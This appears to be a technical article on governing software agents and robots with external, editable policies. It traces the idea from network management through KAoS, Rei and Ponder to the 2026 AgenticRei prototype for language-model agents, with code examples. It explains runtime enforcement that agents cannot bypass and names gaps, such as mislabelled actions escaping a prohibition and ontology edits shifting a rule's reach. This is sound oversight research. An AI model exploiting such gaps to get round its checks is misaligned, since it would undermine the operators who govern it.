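# Governing autonomous agents with external, editable rules instead of hard-coded behaviour

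## What an external policy is and where the idea came from

An external policy is a rule about what a software agent or robot may, must or must not do, which people keep outside the agent's own program and can change while the agent runs. A hard-coded constraint, by contrast, exists only inside the program and changes only when a programmer edits the code. A robot's speed limit, for example, could be a number in the navigation code, which the operator cannot access, or a policy in a separate store, which the operator can look up, lower for an afternoon, or amend with an exception for emergencies. Engineers who ran large computer networks developed the idea in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Researchers on software agents and robots took it up soon after, and in 2026 it returned as a way to control agents built on language models.

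### The vocabulary

An agent is a program or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. For example, a program that looks after an office's nightly backups is an agent if it decides for itself which machine to copy first. An action is one identifiable thing the agent does, such as deleting a file or driving forward. A norm is a standard of behaviour that applies to an agent and that the agent can break, such as "robots should keep to the right of the path". A policy is an explicit set of rules that a machine can read or enforce, and is one way of writing norms down. The keep-right norm becomes a policy when someone puts it into a file that a program can use to check a robot's route.

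Most rules in a policy either limit what an agent may do or require it to act. An authorisation permits or forbids an action in a given context. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples that any agent may read a public document and that no agent may delete a user record. An obligation requires an action. *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues) gives the example that a robot must beep before it moves. A dispensation releases an agent from an obligation in stated circumstances. For example, the same robot might not have to beep on a hospital ward at night.

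An ontology supplies the terms for the things that rules govern. It is a formal, shared description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. In a medical ontology, a paediatric oncology record is a kind of health record, which is a kind of protected health information. A rule against reading protected health information therefore covers the oncology record even if the rule doesn't name it.

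### The definition, taken apart

In 2004, Jeffrey Bradshaw of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida defined a policy as an "enforceable, well-specified constraint". It limits how an actor, such as a robot, may carry out a "machine-executable action" in a particular situation. Much of the work on agents and robots uses this definition.

"Enforceable" is the hardest requirement to meet. To enforce a policy, as Johnson and colleagues describe it, a system must catch the action as the agent attempts it, translate it into the language of the policy, compare the two and act on the result. "Be considerate to the astronaut" fails at the first step, because no component can recognize an inconsiderate act as such. "Machine-executable action" limits policies to what an agent does, so they don't cover its beliefs or aims. The actor can be one robot or a whole class. A rule that Robot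 X must beep before moving covers only that robot, while a rule that robots must warn before moving also covers any robot that joins the team later and lets each warn in the way it can, by beeping or by flashing its lights. The situation can include facts that the robot's programmers never thought of, such as the time of day or the temperature outside.

The word "constraint" fits permissions only loosely, because a permission alone does not restrict anyone. A permission's effect depends on the default. In Joshi and colleagues' example policy, agents may do nothing without explicit permission, so an agent could read nothing if the policy did not permit it to read public documents. If agents could instead do whatever no rule forbids, the same permission would have no effect unless it made an exception to a prohibition.

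The definition doesn't specify where the constraint is located, so a speed limit compiled into a motor controller would meet it. The requirement that a policy be external comes from a second formulation, in *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems* by Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari. In that formulation, policies regulate the parts of a system while it runs, without changing their code or requiring their consent or cooperation. An external, editable rule has to satisfy both formulations.

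Roboticists also use "policy" to mean a complete mapping from states to actions. The word has the same meaning in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Such a mapping gives an action for every state the agent can be in, so it determines the agent's entire behaviour. A policy in Bradshaw's sense leaves most of that behaviour unchanged. A robot can have both. For example, its learned mapping might select a left turn when a written rule forbids it from entering the corridor on the left.

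### Network managers and the nightly backup

The oldest ancestor of the external policy is access control on shared computers. Boutaba and Aib, in *Policy-Based Management*, trace it to 1960s mainframes and, among other things, to a table that Butler Lampson proposed in 1969. Each entry in the table lists the rights that one part of the system has over one object, such as a file or a process. Editing the table changes what programs can do without changing the programs themselves. In 1985 Deborah Estrin applied access rules to networks that connected several organisations. Keeping every outsider out would have defeated the networks' purpose, so the rules had to be selective: only computer science researchers at MIT may reach the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, while users from two other organisations may reach MIT's electronic mail.

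These rules govern who may access what. Doctoral work by Robinson, Moffett and Twidle, supervised by Morris Sloman at Imperial College London, extended the idea to what an automated manager should do. Boutaba and Aib date the recognition of policy as a way of managing systems to that work, in 1988. The managers, which could be people or programs, watched a network for failures and overloads and took corrective action.

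Sloman explained in a lecture, *Policy Agents*, that traditional systems kept the policy in the manager's code. To change the policy, an engineer had to edit the program, recompile it, stop the running agent and load the new version. Banks, transport systems and telephone networks have to work around the clock and cannot stop for that. In Sloman's example, an archiver must back up the staff PCs every night at 1 am. If the rule is kept outside the archiver, an administrator can change 1 am to 3 am without touching the code. A request to back up the PCs once, now, would be a command rather than a policy, because a policy stays in force until somebody changes or removes it.

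In that rule, "staff PCs" names a domain, Sloman's term for a group of objects that people put together so that one policy can apply to all of them. When someone adds a new computer to the group, the backup rule covers it without any change to the rule. In the earlier *Policy Driven Management for Distributed Systems* (1994), Sloman also pointed out that the same automated manager can serve in different environments under different policies.

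This work also centres on the division into authorisations and obligations. An obligation does not include permission to carry it out. The archiver can be obliged to back up the PCs and still fail every night because nobody wrote the authorisation that lets it do so. Sloman uses "negative obligation" to mean a duty to refrain, such as the rule that tutors must not tell students their results before the final examination meeting. In later work on agents, the same phrase means a waived duty, or dispensation.

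By 1999 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, was working on a common policy framework in which one component decides about an action and another carries out the decision. Writing around 2013, Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari still saw no real large-scale deployment of policy management.

### Social laws for robots

A network manager can make decisions for a whole network. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, then at Stanford, considered a less orderly setting, a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. Their first paper on the subject was *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992), and *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995) treats it more fully.

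Shoham and Tennenholtz rejected two obvious solutions. The first was to have one programmer write the code for all the robots, but no single person will control them all, and the rest would need reprogramming whenever a robot was added or removed. The second was to let programmers do as they liked and have the robots resolve each conflict as it arose, by negotiating or by appealing to a central controller. But the robots might then have to negotiate at every step, or the controller might receive more appeals than it could handle. A social law lies between these extremes. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots meet head-on, and they don't have to negotiate. Each programmer gives up some plans and in exchange can count on how the other robots will behave. Shoham and Tennenholtz credited Moses and Tennenholtz with making the idea explicit.

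Shoham and Tennenholtz added an analysis of two sets of traffic laws for imagined robots on a square grid. Under the first, every robot moves constantly along a single snaking loop that passes through every point. Robots never collide, even if they cannot sense one another, but one may have to tour the whole grid to reach a point next door, so the longest journey grows with the square of the grid's side. The second lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original and lets robots through junctions in order of arrival. It also prevents collisions, and because it restricts movement less, robots can plan routes close to the best possible, but they must be able to detect others one step away. Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could work out useful laws from a description of the agents and their goals. In general the problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem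 whose solutions a computer can check quickly, but they identified conditions under which it becomes tractable.

A social law of this kind is shared by all the agents, but it is hard-coded into each one, so it is not external in the network managers' sense. The designers decide on the law before anything runs, and each programmer then builds a robot to obey it. The guarantee holds only if every programmer complies.

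### KAoS, Rei and the return in 2026

In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues trace the idea of social laws for agents back to the laws built into the circuitry of Isaac Asimov's fictional robots. In their account, research on social laws had divided by 2003 into work on norms and work on policies. Norms are fixed in advance by designers or learned and adopted by the agents through their own deliberation, and are upheld by incentives and sanctions. Policies are put into force or withdrawn at any time by someone with recognised authority, without the agents' consent. Work on norms grew into a field with its own meetings, including the symposium that produced AISB's *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), with a preface by Guido Boella, Leon van der Torre and Harko Verhagen.

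Bradshaw's group began KAoS, the system in the 2003 paper, in the mid-1990s and developed it with money from NASA and from DARPA, the American military's research agency. KAoS applied the network managers' methods to the agents that the social-laws research was about. People could change the rules at run time, and software outside the agent enforced them. The rules drew on an ontology, as do those of Rei, a policy language from the same years. Rei is the main contribution of Lalana Kagal's dissertation, *A Policy-Based Approach to Governing Autonomous Behavior in Distributed Environments*, at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Like Sloman, Kagal wanted people to be able to modify behaviour without disturbing the mechanisms underneath. Rei differs from KAoS on consent, because Kagal held that an agent may choose whether to accept a particular norm. Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari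 found no sign that Rei was developed further after 2005.

In June 2026 Kagal and three colleagues brought back the Rei policy language for agents that run on language models. Such an agent can install software, handle data and send messages to other agents, and putting rules in the model's instructions does not guarantee that it will follow them. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype, AgenticRei, that intercepts each action and checks it against Rei rules in a logic engine outside the model. One rule lets an agent install software on a company machine but requires it to notify the head of information security. The prototype still simulates credential checks, and its connection to production systems is unfinished.

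### Enforcement without consent, and before the harm

Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari describe two features of classic policy enforcement. It does not require the governed component to consent to a policy or even know that one exists. Wherever possible, it also acts in advance to prevent a faulty or malicious component from doing damage.

The first feature matters because faulty agents are the ones that most need the rule. If the agent's own code enforced the rule, a bug could disable the enforcement. Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) argued in *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that when enforcement is external, a malicious or buggy agent can't exempt itself any more than a well-written one can. The second feature matters most where harm is hard to undo. For example, one KAoS policy from a military experiment forbade members of a headquarters group to send unencrypted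 messages to anyone outside it, a breach that punishing the sender afterwards could not undo.

Both features fit prohibitions better than duties. A system can block a forbidden message, but it has nothing to block when an agent fails to do what it should. Sloman's obligation policies depended on well-behaved agents that interpret the rules themselves, and three decades of work have not removed the difficulty. AgenticRei passes an obligation to the agent along with the result of the permitted action and sets a deadline. If the agent misses the deadline, AgenticRei raises an alarm, which is useful but doesn't prevent the failure.

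Sloman's backup rule raises questions that apply to any external rule. Should the start time be set in a policy or in the archiver's code? What stops the archiver if it starts at noon? Who may change 1 am to 3 am, given that whoever can edit the rule controls the agent? Will the administrator who reads the rule understand what the archiver will do because of it?

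## Putting a rule in the agent, in the ontology or in a policy

Suppose a fleet of robots must follow the rule "warn before moving". Programmers can write the rule into each robot's movement code, a modeller can add it to the ontology as a fact about robots, or an operator can keep it in a policy separate from both. In normal operation, the robots may behave the same way in all three cases. The differences appear when the fleet changes or when a robot moves without warning.

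Johnson and colleagues argued in 2006 for putting rules in a policy. Most roboticists at the time built constraints such as speed limits into the robot's reactive behaviours or its planning layer, so hardly anyone but the developer understood them. A developer could expose a limit as a setting, but an operator with several makes of robot then had to manage different settings for each. A setting also has no context, so the operator could not add an exception for emergencies.

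The most striking example from Johnson and colleagues is an accident in which an unmanned aircraft followed an accidental command to taxi at 155 knots. The operators knew the speed limits for taxiing, but the aircraft had no such information. Either an external speed check or a limit in the aircraft's own code could have prevented the accident, so it is better evidence for having a limit than for putting it in any particular place. The case for an external limit depends on how much people gain from being able to see and change it. Johnson and colleagues had not measured that gain and named quantitative metrics as their next step.

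Developers of ordinary business software have the same problem with rules about access to data. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a to-do-list application that refuses a request unless the user is an administrator or the list's owner, reader or editor. In the program, this check takes four nested conditions, most of them negative, and a programmer can easily drop a "not". An auditor has to read the code to find out whether editors can do everything readers can. Adding a kind of user means changing the code in several places. With Cedar, a policy language that Amazon uses in its cloud services, the conditions go into a separate text. The program makes a single call to an engine that evaluates them, and that call stays the same when the rules change.

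### In the agent's code

The simplest way to make Robot X beep when it moves is to put the beep at the start of its move routine. The robot then beeps whenever the routine runs, without a lookup or a network connection. However, the rule covers only movements that go through the routine. If a separate reflex drives the wheels to back away from an obstacle, the robot moves without beeping.

An on/off flag lets the operator silence Robot X for the night without calling a programmer. But the programmer has already decided that the operator can change only whether this robot beeps. The operator cannot use the flag to switch to flashing lights instead, or to silence the robot only near the wards.

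When a new robot arrives, its programmer has to write the beeping routine again, and nothing alerts the operator if the programmer forgets. A robot with lights and no horn needs a different routine and probably a different flag. An exception for emergencies is harder to add, because a programmer must put a condition in every robot's code and give every robot a way to learn of an emergency. With flags alone, the operator would have to switch off the beep on each robot when a fire breaks out and remember to switch it back on afterwards. A rule that developers train into a language model is even harder to inspect, since no line of code contains it.

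### In the ontology

The ontology may already contain the terms "robot", "moving" and "warning", so it is tempting to put the rule there too. Both KAoS and AgenticRei use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for ontologies. A program called a reasoner reads the ontology together with recorded facts and derives whatever follows from them. In the logical notation behind OWL, a modeller could write the rule as an axiom:

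Robot ⊓ Moving ⊑ ∃performs.Warning

The left side is the class of things that are both robots and moving. The symbol ⊑ means that this class is contained in the class on the right, the things that perform at least one warning. So every moving robot performs a warning. The axiom leaves out "before", which a modeller could add by giving each move and each warning a time, but the difficulty would be the same.

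Suppose the records show that R7 is a robot and is moving, but contain nothing about a warning. The reasoner places R7 in the class on the left of the axiom and therefore in the class on the right. It concludes that R7 has performed some warning, of unknown time and kind, and reports no breach.

The reasoner is working correctly, because OWL treats a missing statement as unknown rather than false (the open-world assumption). This suits general knowledge. If every patient has a mother and a patient's file does not name one, the reasoner should conclude that the mother exists and the file is incomplete. But if a rule of conduct requires a robot to give a warning and the robot stays silent, the reasoner will infer by the same logic that it gave one.

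Suppose a technician listens to a recording and adds the fact that R7 gave no warning. The axiom implies that R7 did give one, so the knowledge base is now inconsistent. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the reasoner can no longer give useful answers about R7 or any other robot. Somebody has to withdraw a statement to repair the knowledge base. If they keep both the axiom and the record of R7's movement, they have to withdraw the true report of the breach.

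People who write business rules distinguish rules that express a necessity from rules that express an obligation. Safari Books Online's *Deontic Rules*, a textbook section, gives an example of a necessity: each employee was born on at most one date. No employee can break that rule, so if a database lists two birth dates for one employee, the database is wrong. "Warn before moving" is an obligation, but the axiom mistakenly treats it as a necessity. BRCommunity's *How would SBVR support the kind of inference needed for decisions*, which concerns a standard for stating business rules, sets out what follows from each kind of rule. In the robot's case, if R7 moves and nobody knows whether it warned, a necessity implies that it did, while an obligation leaves the question open. If R7 is known to have moved without warning, a necessity produces a contradiction and an obligation produces a violation.

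If the ontology states that every moving robot performs a warning, the reasoner will conclude this even about a newly registered robot that has neither a horn nor lights. A robot that can only flash its lights is easier to handle, because the modeller can declare flashing to be a kind of warning. The modeller cannot make an exception for emergencies such as fires by adding a statement, because in OWL a new statement never cancels a conclusion that already follows. The axiom has to be rewritten as "every moving robot that is not in an emergency performs a warning", and the reasoner can then apply it only where the records establish that there is no emergency.

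A programmer could get around the open-world reading by searching the records for moving robots with no recorded warning. This search finds R7, but it treats a missing record as a missing warning, which the axiom does not. The search therefore now serves as the rule, and the axiom interferes with it.

### Prohibitions as impossible actions

A designer can make a similar mistake inside an agent's planner. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, build on an earlier design for agents that form intentions and hold to them until they reach a goal. They point out that such an agent can treat a policy in only two ways. If its designers leave the policy out of its knowledge, the agent ignores it. If they represent forbidden actions as impossible to execute, the agent obeys blindly, even when obeying does harm.

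A planner searches only through sequences of actions that its model counts as possible. If the model counts a forbidden action as impossible, the planner never considers it. For example, suppose a robot is blocking a fire exit when its horn breaks. If its model counts moving without a warning as impossible, the robot finds no plan that clears the exit. It also cannot tell the operator that a rule is the obstacle, because its model does not distinguish a forbidden move from driving through a solid wall.

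People want blind obedience to some prohibitions. An operator may prefer a robot that never considers entering the operating theatre to one that weighs the rule against its errand. But the operator can get that strictness without giving the robot a false model of what it can do, by blocking the action from outside while the robot's model still lists it as possible and forbidden. Meyer and Inclezan separate possibility from permission for a related reason, which is to let the person in charge of the agent set how strictly it must comply.

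### In a policy

In *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) made the same separation in KAoS. Their model has one dimension for what an actor is able to do and another for what it may or must do. An action is available to the actor only if it is both possible and permitted.

A KAoS policy is a separate entry in the knowledge base. It is an authorisation, an obligation or a dispensation, and it specifies the class of actions it controls. An obligation also specifies a trigger. For the warning rule, the actors are robots, the trigger is moving and the required action is warning. The entry records only that the obligation exists, not whether any robot has fulfilled it. The knowledge base can therefore also record R7's failure to warn without contradiction.

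KAoS policies are also written in OWL, so the language does not distinguish a policy from an axiom. The axiom describes what robots do, whereas the policy entry specifies what somebody requires of them, using the terms "robot", "move" and "warn" from the ontology.

Because the rule takes its terms from the ontology, it also covers new robots, and robots that can only flash their lights, if the ontology lists flashing as a kind of warning. For emergencies, the operator adds a dispensation and leaves the original rule unchanged. Johnson and colleagues demonstrated a comparable exception, in which software lifted a no-entry rule so that robots could help at a fire.

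Johnson and colleagues write that the beeping rule needed no code in any individual robot. That is true of the rule itself, but each robot still needed its own routine for beeping, and each make needed a thin layer of software to translate the shared vocabulary into commands for its hardware. Only the decision about when to warn was made outside the robot. A robot with no means of warning would have an obligation it could not meet, but an operator could at least see this problem.

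### One prohibition, many kinds of record

Joshi and colleagues' rule against reading protected health information borrows from the ontology in the same way, on a larger scale. When AgenticRei loads its files, the reasoner works out every class that falls under the prohibited one, so a request to read a patient treatment plan matches the prohibition. If someone later adds genetic test results to the ontology as another kind of protected health information, the prohibition covers them too, without any edit to the policy.

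Joshi and colleagues contrast this with Cedar and Rego, another widely used policy language. They argue that a policy author using those languages must list each type of record or maintain a separate list, and that a missing type goes unprotected until somebody notices. This overstates the difference for Cedar, whose rules can refer to groups that contain other groups. In Cutler and colleagues' to-do-list application, an intern can read a list because the team of interns belongs to the list's readers. Similarly, a policy author could forbid agents to read anything in a group for protected health information and add new categories to that group. A missing type also does less harm where the default is to refuse, as in AgenticRei, because the agent cannot read the record unless some wider permission covers it.

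For Joshi and colleagues, "extending the domain ontology *is* the policy update". This is convenient, but it means that any edit to the ontology may be a policy update, even if the editor doesn't intend one. Suppose a data modeller tidying the classification moves appointment records under protected health information. Agents that send patients appointment reminders then lose access to those records. If the modeller instead moves genetic test results out of protected health information and into a new class for research data, the prohibition no longer covers them, and any agent with a general permission to read research data can open them. The text of the policy stays the same in both cases, so a reviewer who compares yesterday's rules with today's finds no difference.

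Cutler and colleagues give a small example of the same effect in an application for sharing program code. One version of its policy has two rules, one for exactly the action "write" and one for exactly "triage". A second version has a single rule for any action that falls under either of them. The two versions permit the same requests until someone adds a new action to the vocabulary as a kind of "write", which only the single rule covers.

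Automatic checks catch only part of this. Cedar's vocabulary is defined in a file called a schema, and *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a validator that checks every entity, attribute and action in a policy against it. The validator catches a misspelt name or a class that no longer exists, but not a class that has grown. AgenticRei records a fingerprint of the loaded policy knowledge base with each decision, which helps an investigator establish later which version was in force, provided that the fingerprint covers the ontology files as well as the rules. To prevent the problem, an organisation would have to treat edits to the relevant part of the ontology as rule changes and have the same people approve both.

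The table compares the three placements for "warn before moving".

| | In the agent's code | In the ontology, as an axiom | In a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the rule | The programmer, and the operator where the programmer has provided a setting | Whoever maintains the ontology | Whoever has authority over the policy, and indirectly whoever edits the ontology |
| How far it reaches | The robots whose programmers included it | Everything listed as a robot, even a robot that cannot warn | Every listed robot whose actions pass through an enforcement point |
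| Speed | No lookup, so it suits fast control loops | Reasoning takes time, mostly when facts and axioms are loaded | From a few microseconds to about ten milliseconds per check |
| Visibility | People who can read the program | People who can read the ontology, where it looks like a fact | Operators, auditors and agents that can read policies |
| What a violation looks like | A silent move, with nothing to mark it as a breach | An inferred warning, or an inconsistent knowledge base | A blocked move, or an unfulfilled obligation on record |
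| How it fails | One programmer forgets it, or another routine bypasses it | One true report of a breach makes the reasoner useless | The engine breaks down, an action gets the wrong label, or an edit to a class shifts the rule's reach |

### What the policy costs

An external policy needs an engine to evaluate it, and people then have to trust the engine as well as the agent. Designers also have to decide what happens when a check goes wrong. AgenticRei refuses the action after any internal failure, including a timeout. This prevents a forbidden action from going ahead, but a breakdown in the engine then stops every agent that depends on it. When a single rule produces an error, Cedar's engine ignores that rule and decides using the others, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Ignoring a faulty permission results in a refusal, but ignoring a faulty prohibition lets the forbidden action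 go ahead if some permission covers the request. Cedar's validator is partly meant to catch such errors before the rule comes into use.

Checking also takes time. In KAoS, it delayed an action by about ten milliseconds if a current policy applied to it, and caused no significant delay otherwise. AgenticRei takes less than ten milliseconds per decision, nearly all of it spent communicating with the engine. Cedar is much faster, deciding requests to a document-sharing application in a median of four to five microseconds with rules and data already in memory. A robot moving at one metre per second travels one centimetre in ten milliseconds, which hardly matters if the action is a beep. Johnson and colleagues nevertheless exclude low-level control with real-time constraints from their approach. Control of a robot's balance therefore stays in its code, although a policy can adjust the settings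 of a fast control loop, such as how far the robot keeps from obstacles.

Changing a rule can take longer than checking one. Jung and colleagues found that, on a desktop computer from 2004, KAoS took up to 16 seconds to load its core ontologies, usually less than 340 milliseconds to add a policy, and a few milliseconds to answer a query. These delays are much shorter than the time a programmer needs to edit, test and reinstall a robot's software.

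The greater burden is human work. In *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning* (2003), Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues compared KAoS and Rei with Ponder, a policy language for distributed systems. KAoS rules refer to abstract kinds of action, such as encrypted communication. Before such a rule can be enforced on a particular platform, a programmer has to write a component that recognises the action there. Tonti and colleagues call this a non-trivial task that demands a deep understanding of both the action and the platform. A Ponder rule refers directly to an operation of a particular program object, which makes it easier to enforce but ties it to that operation. An organisation that wants one rule to cover many kinds of robot therefore has to do separate programming for each kind.

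The vocabulary also needs upkeep. Organisations that share policies have to agree on a common ontology. KAoS has a graphical editor so that users don't have to write OWL, but the editor needs further development whenever the underlying ontologies change significantly. More than twenty years later, Joshi and colleagues still list the need for specialists in both governance and formal logic as an open problem.

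A policy can govern only actions that people have named and that some component can detect, so some of what matters falls outside it. Jung and colleagues require the ontology to contain only the actions relevant to policy, not everything an agent can do. This keeps the vocabulary manageable, but somebody has to foresee which actions will be relevant. Even a simple duty such as warning is only partly observable. An enforcement point can register the command to the horn, but without a microphone it cannot establish that the horn sounded, and even a microphone would not show that anyone heard it. AgenticRei relies on a component that converts each action into a subject, an action and a resource before the engine evaluates it. If that component labels a treatment plan as an ordinary document, the prohibition on health information does not apply, and the engine cannot detect the mistake.

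### Is a policy only code in another place?

A sceptical programmer could reply that putting a rule in a policy instead of the agent merely moves code around. A policy is also text that a machine interprets, the people who write it make mistakes as programmers do, and a condition has the same effect in a policy file as in a move routine. The software industry calls the approach "policies as code".

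Moving a rule out of a program's code is not enough to make it editable while the system runs. Ponder's users wrote their rules separately from the programs that the rules governed, but its compiler turned each policy into a Java class, and Tonti and colleagues note that policies therefore could not be changed at runtime. The separation only made a rule easier for an administrator to read than a condition deep inside a program.

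When people can change a policy at run time, one party can control the rule while another controls the program. A hospital's safety officer can require robots to warn before moving without seeing the manufacturers' code, and a manufacturer cannot drop the requirement in a software update. A configuration flag gives the safety officer much less control, because the manufacturer decides which flags exist. The separation depends on how the organisation assigns permissions. If the same programmer controls the robot's code, the policy file and the enforcement point, the policy is largely just a tidier way of arranging the program.

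The other part of the defence is that people can check what a rule does before they use it. No method can determine, for every pair of ordinary programs, whether the two behave alike. Cedar's designers therefore left out general loops, prevented rules from changing anything outside themselves, and made the order of the rules irrelevant. These restrictions let a tool translate Cedar rules into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Someone editing the rules can then check whether the new rules refuse any request that the old ones allow.

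Cutler and colleagues illustrate this with their to-do-list application. Under the original rules, any user may create a list or see the lists they own, except that interns may not create lists. An editor tries to merge these into one seemingly equivalent rule, under which any user except an intern may do either thing. The solver finds a counterexample in which an intern asks to see their own lists, which the old rules allow and the new rule refuses. Translating and solving such questions took about 75 milliseconds on average across the three applications they evaluated. If a programmer made the same change in ordinary code, tests on many users could still miss this case.

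This advantage shrinks as a policy language approaches a full programming language. Rego is more expressive than Cedar because it lets developers define recursive rules and their own ways of combining evidence. It belongs to a family of languages based on Datalog, for which program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell in every case whether two programs are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar, so their judgement that its rules are at least as readable as Rego's deserves some caution, but the undecidability is a mathematical result that does not depend on them. They also found that Rego slowed down when its rules had to trace membership through nested groups. A developer can avoid the slowdown by having the application work out the memberships in advance, but this puts part of the rule back in the code.

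Cedar can only permit or forbid actions, so it cannot directly express a duty such as the warning rule. A policy writer could forbid robots to move unless a warning has just been recorded, but Joshi and colleagues regard this kind of construction as a workaround. Rei can state the duty and its exceptions directly, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks static analysis to check a policy for conflicts before it takes effect.

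## What policy languages can express

Joshi and colleagues' rule about installing software allows an agent to do so on any machine the company manages, but requires it to notify the chief information security officer (CISO) afterwards. Any of the main policy languages can express the permission, but fewer can express the duty to notify. More expressive languages tend to be slower to evaluate and harder to check.

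### What a rule has to contain

The permission specifies an actor (any agent), an action (installing software) and a target (a managed machine). It could also depend on context, such as the time of day or whether somebody has approved the installation. The decision point, the component that compares a proposed action with the policy, uses these elements to determine whether the rule applies. It also needs the rule's modality, meaning whether the rule permits, forbids or requires the action, or waives a requirement. A duty also needs a trigger, which tells the agent when the duty begins. It usually needs a deadline too, because without one, an agent that has not sent the notice may still comply by sending it later.

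No set of rules covers every possible action, so the decision point needs a default for the rest. In KAoS, an administrator chooses one of two defaults for each group of agents. Agents in what KAoS's developers call a democracy may do anything that no rule forbids, while agents in a tyranny may do only what some rule permits. Cedar always refuses an action that no rule permits. Tonti and colleagues point out that Ponder had no way to state a default, so the same rules could allow an action on one system and block it on another.

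The decision point may also lack some of the facts. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a cautious solution in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*. If a value is missing, KAoS assumes that the action falls within a prohibition and outside a permission. For example, if it can't tell where a message is going, a ban on messages to outsiders applies, but a permission to write to colleagues does not.

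Even a complete rule has no effect unless a component can intercept the action it governs. The KAoS editor lists only actions for which a programmer has already supplied an enforcement component, so administrators can't put an unenforceable rule into force.

### Event-triggered rules in Ponder

Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, in *The Ponder Policy Specification Language*, present a language that grew out of ten years of work at Imperial College. In Ponder, the permission and the duty become separate policies:

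```
inst auth+ mayInstall {
  subject  /agents ;
  action   install() ;
  target   /machines/managed ;
}

inst oblig tellCISO {
  on       installed(agent, machine) ;
  subject  /agents ^ {agent} ;
  target   t = /staff/ciso ;
  do       t.notify(agent, machine) ;
}
```

Names such as `/agents` refer to domains, the groups of objects that Sloman introduced. The expression `^ {agent}` refers to the one agent that installed the software. The duty follows the event-condition-action pattern, in which somebody must act when an event occurs and any specified conditions hold. In an example from Damianou and colleagues, a security administrator must disable an account and log the user name after three consecutive failed logins under that name.

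The duty depends on the event, so it applies even if the agent installed the software without permission. This is useful here because a CISO has more reason to hear about an unauthorised installation than an authorised one.

Ponder can also express rules that a simple check on requests could not enforce. An authorisation can include a filter that changes the information an action returns. For example, a location service might give colleagues the room a person is in, but tell outsiders only whether the person is at work. The service has to look up the location before the filter can remove the detail. A "refrain" policy is a ban that the actor's own side enforces. Damianou and colleagues' example forbids test engineers from disclosing results to analysts or developers while testing is in progress. The recipients would probably be glad to get the results early, so the designers did not rely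 on the recipients' systems to block them.

Ponder's main weakness is that it ties each rule to a named operation. The permission above does not cover machines whose operation is named `deploy()` instead of `install()`, although a person would call both actions installing software.

### Classes of action in KAoS

KAoS avoids this problem by defining the action in an ontology. In the logical notation behind OWL, a simplified version of the permission starts with a class:

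AgentInstall ≡ Install ⊓ ∀performedBy.Agent ⊓ ∀hasTarget.ManagedMachine

The symbol ≡ introduces a definition, and ∀performedBy.Agent means that whoever performs the action is an agent. AgentInstall is therefore the class of installations that agents perform on managed machines. A separate entry permits this class of action and records a priority, a time stamp and where the permission is enforced.

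Because actor, action and target are all in one class, a reasoner can compare rules by comparing classes. Suppose another rule forbids agents to change the configuration of hospital machines. If the ontology lists installing software as a kind of configuration change, the reasoner can find that some actions fall under both rules, even though the rules describe the action in different words. An administrator can also ask which rules govern a certain kind of action, or which depend on a certain person's approval.

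KAoS rules are long. One published example, a ban on unencrypted messages from a headquarters group, takes about forty lines of markup, which Uszok and colleagues say people are not meant to read or write directly. In 2003 KAoS could represent duties and detect conflicts between them, but it could enforce only authorisations.

OWL also can't directly express some ordinary rules, such as one that lets agents install software only on machines belonging to their own department. A class can describe agents and machines that have departments, but it can't require an agent and a machine to have the same one. That takes a variable, a placeholder that stands for the same thing wherever it appears in the rule. Bradshaw and colleagues list the lack of variables among OWL's major limitations. A policy writer could write a separate rule for each department, but would have to add another whenever the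 company created a department.

### Variables in Rei

Kagal, Finin and Joshi, in *A Policy Language for a Pervasive Computing Environment*, looked for variables in the ontology and rule languages of the time and did not find the kind they needed. They therefore built Rei on Prolog, a logic programming language, and let its rules draw on ontologies. In slightly simplified Rei, the permission and the duty are:

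```
has(A, right(install(M),
      (agent(A), managed(M), department(A, D), department(M, D))))

has(A, obligation(notifyCISO(M),
      (agent(A), managed(M), installed(A, M))))
```

Words that begin with a capital letter are variables. Since D appears twice in the permission, the agent and the machine must belong to the same department.

Rei also has a separate kind of rule for dispensations, which release an agent from a duty. Kagal and colleagues give the example of a man who no longer has to pay alimony once his former wife remarries. A company could similarly release agents from the duty to notify the CISO about test machines. The agents could still install software on those machines, since the dispensation removes only the duty. In Ponder, an author would have to edit the original rule to add this exception as a condition on the duty.

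Rei can also describe combinations of actions. Permission to do one action and then another does not allow an agent to do the second alone. Agents can also create rules for one another. For example, John can give Mark the right to use the laboratory printer for as long as they work on the same project. An agent that accepts a request to do something is obliged to do it, and gets a dispensation from that obligation if the other agent cancels the request. Policies control which agents may make requests and pass on rights.

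The original Rei engine could determine whether an agent had a right or an obligation, but it could not stop an agent that ignored the result. Rei also lacked some of the analysis that OWL makes possible in KAoS. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, Rei's engine could reason about domain knowledge but not about policy specifications.

### One exam rule in three languages

For their 2003 comparison, Tonti and colleagues wrote the same rule in KAoS, Rei and Ponder. The rule allows professors to send their students the final examination grades, but only in encrypted form and only after the institute's director has approved.

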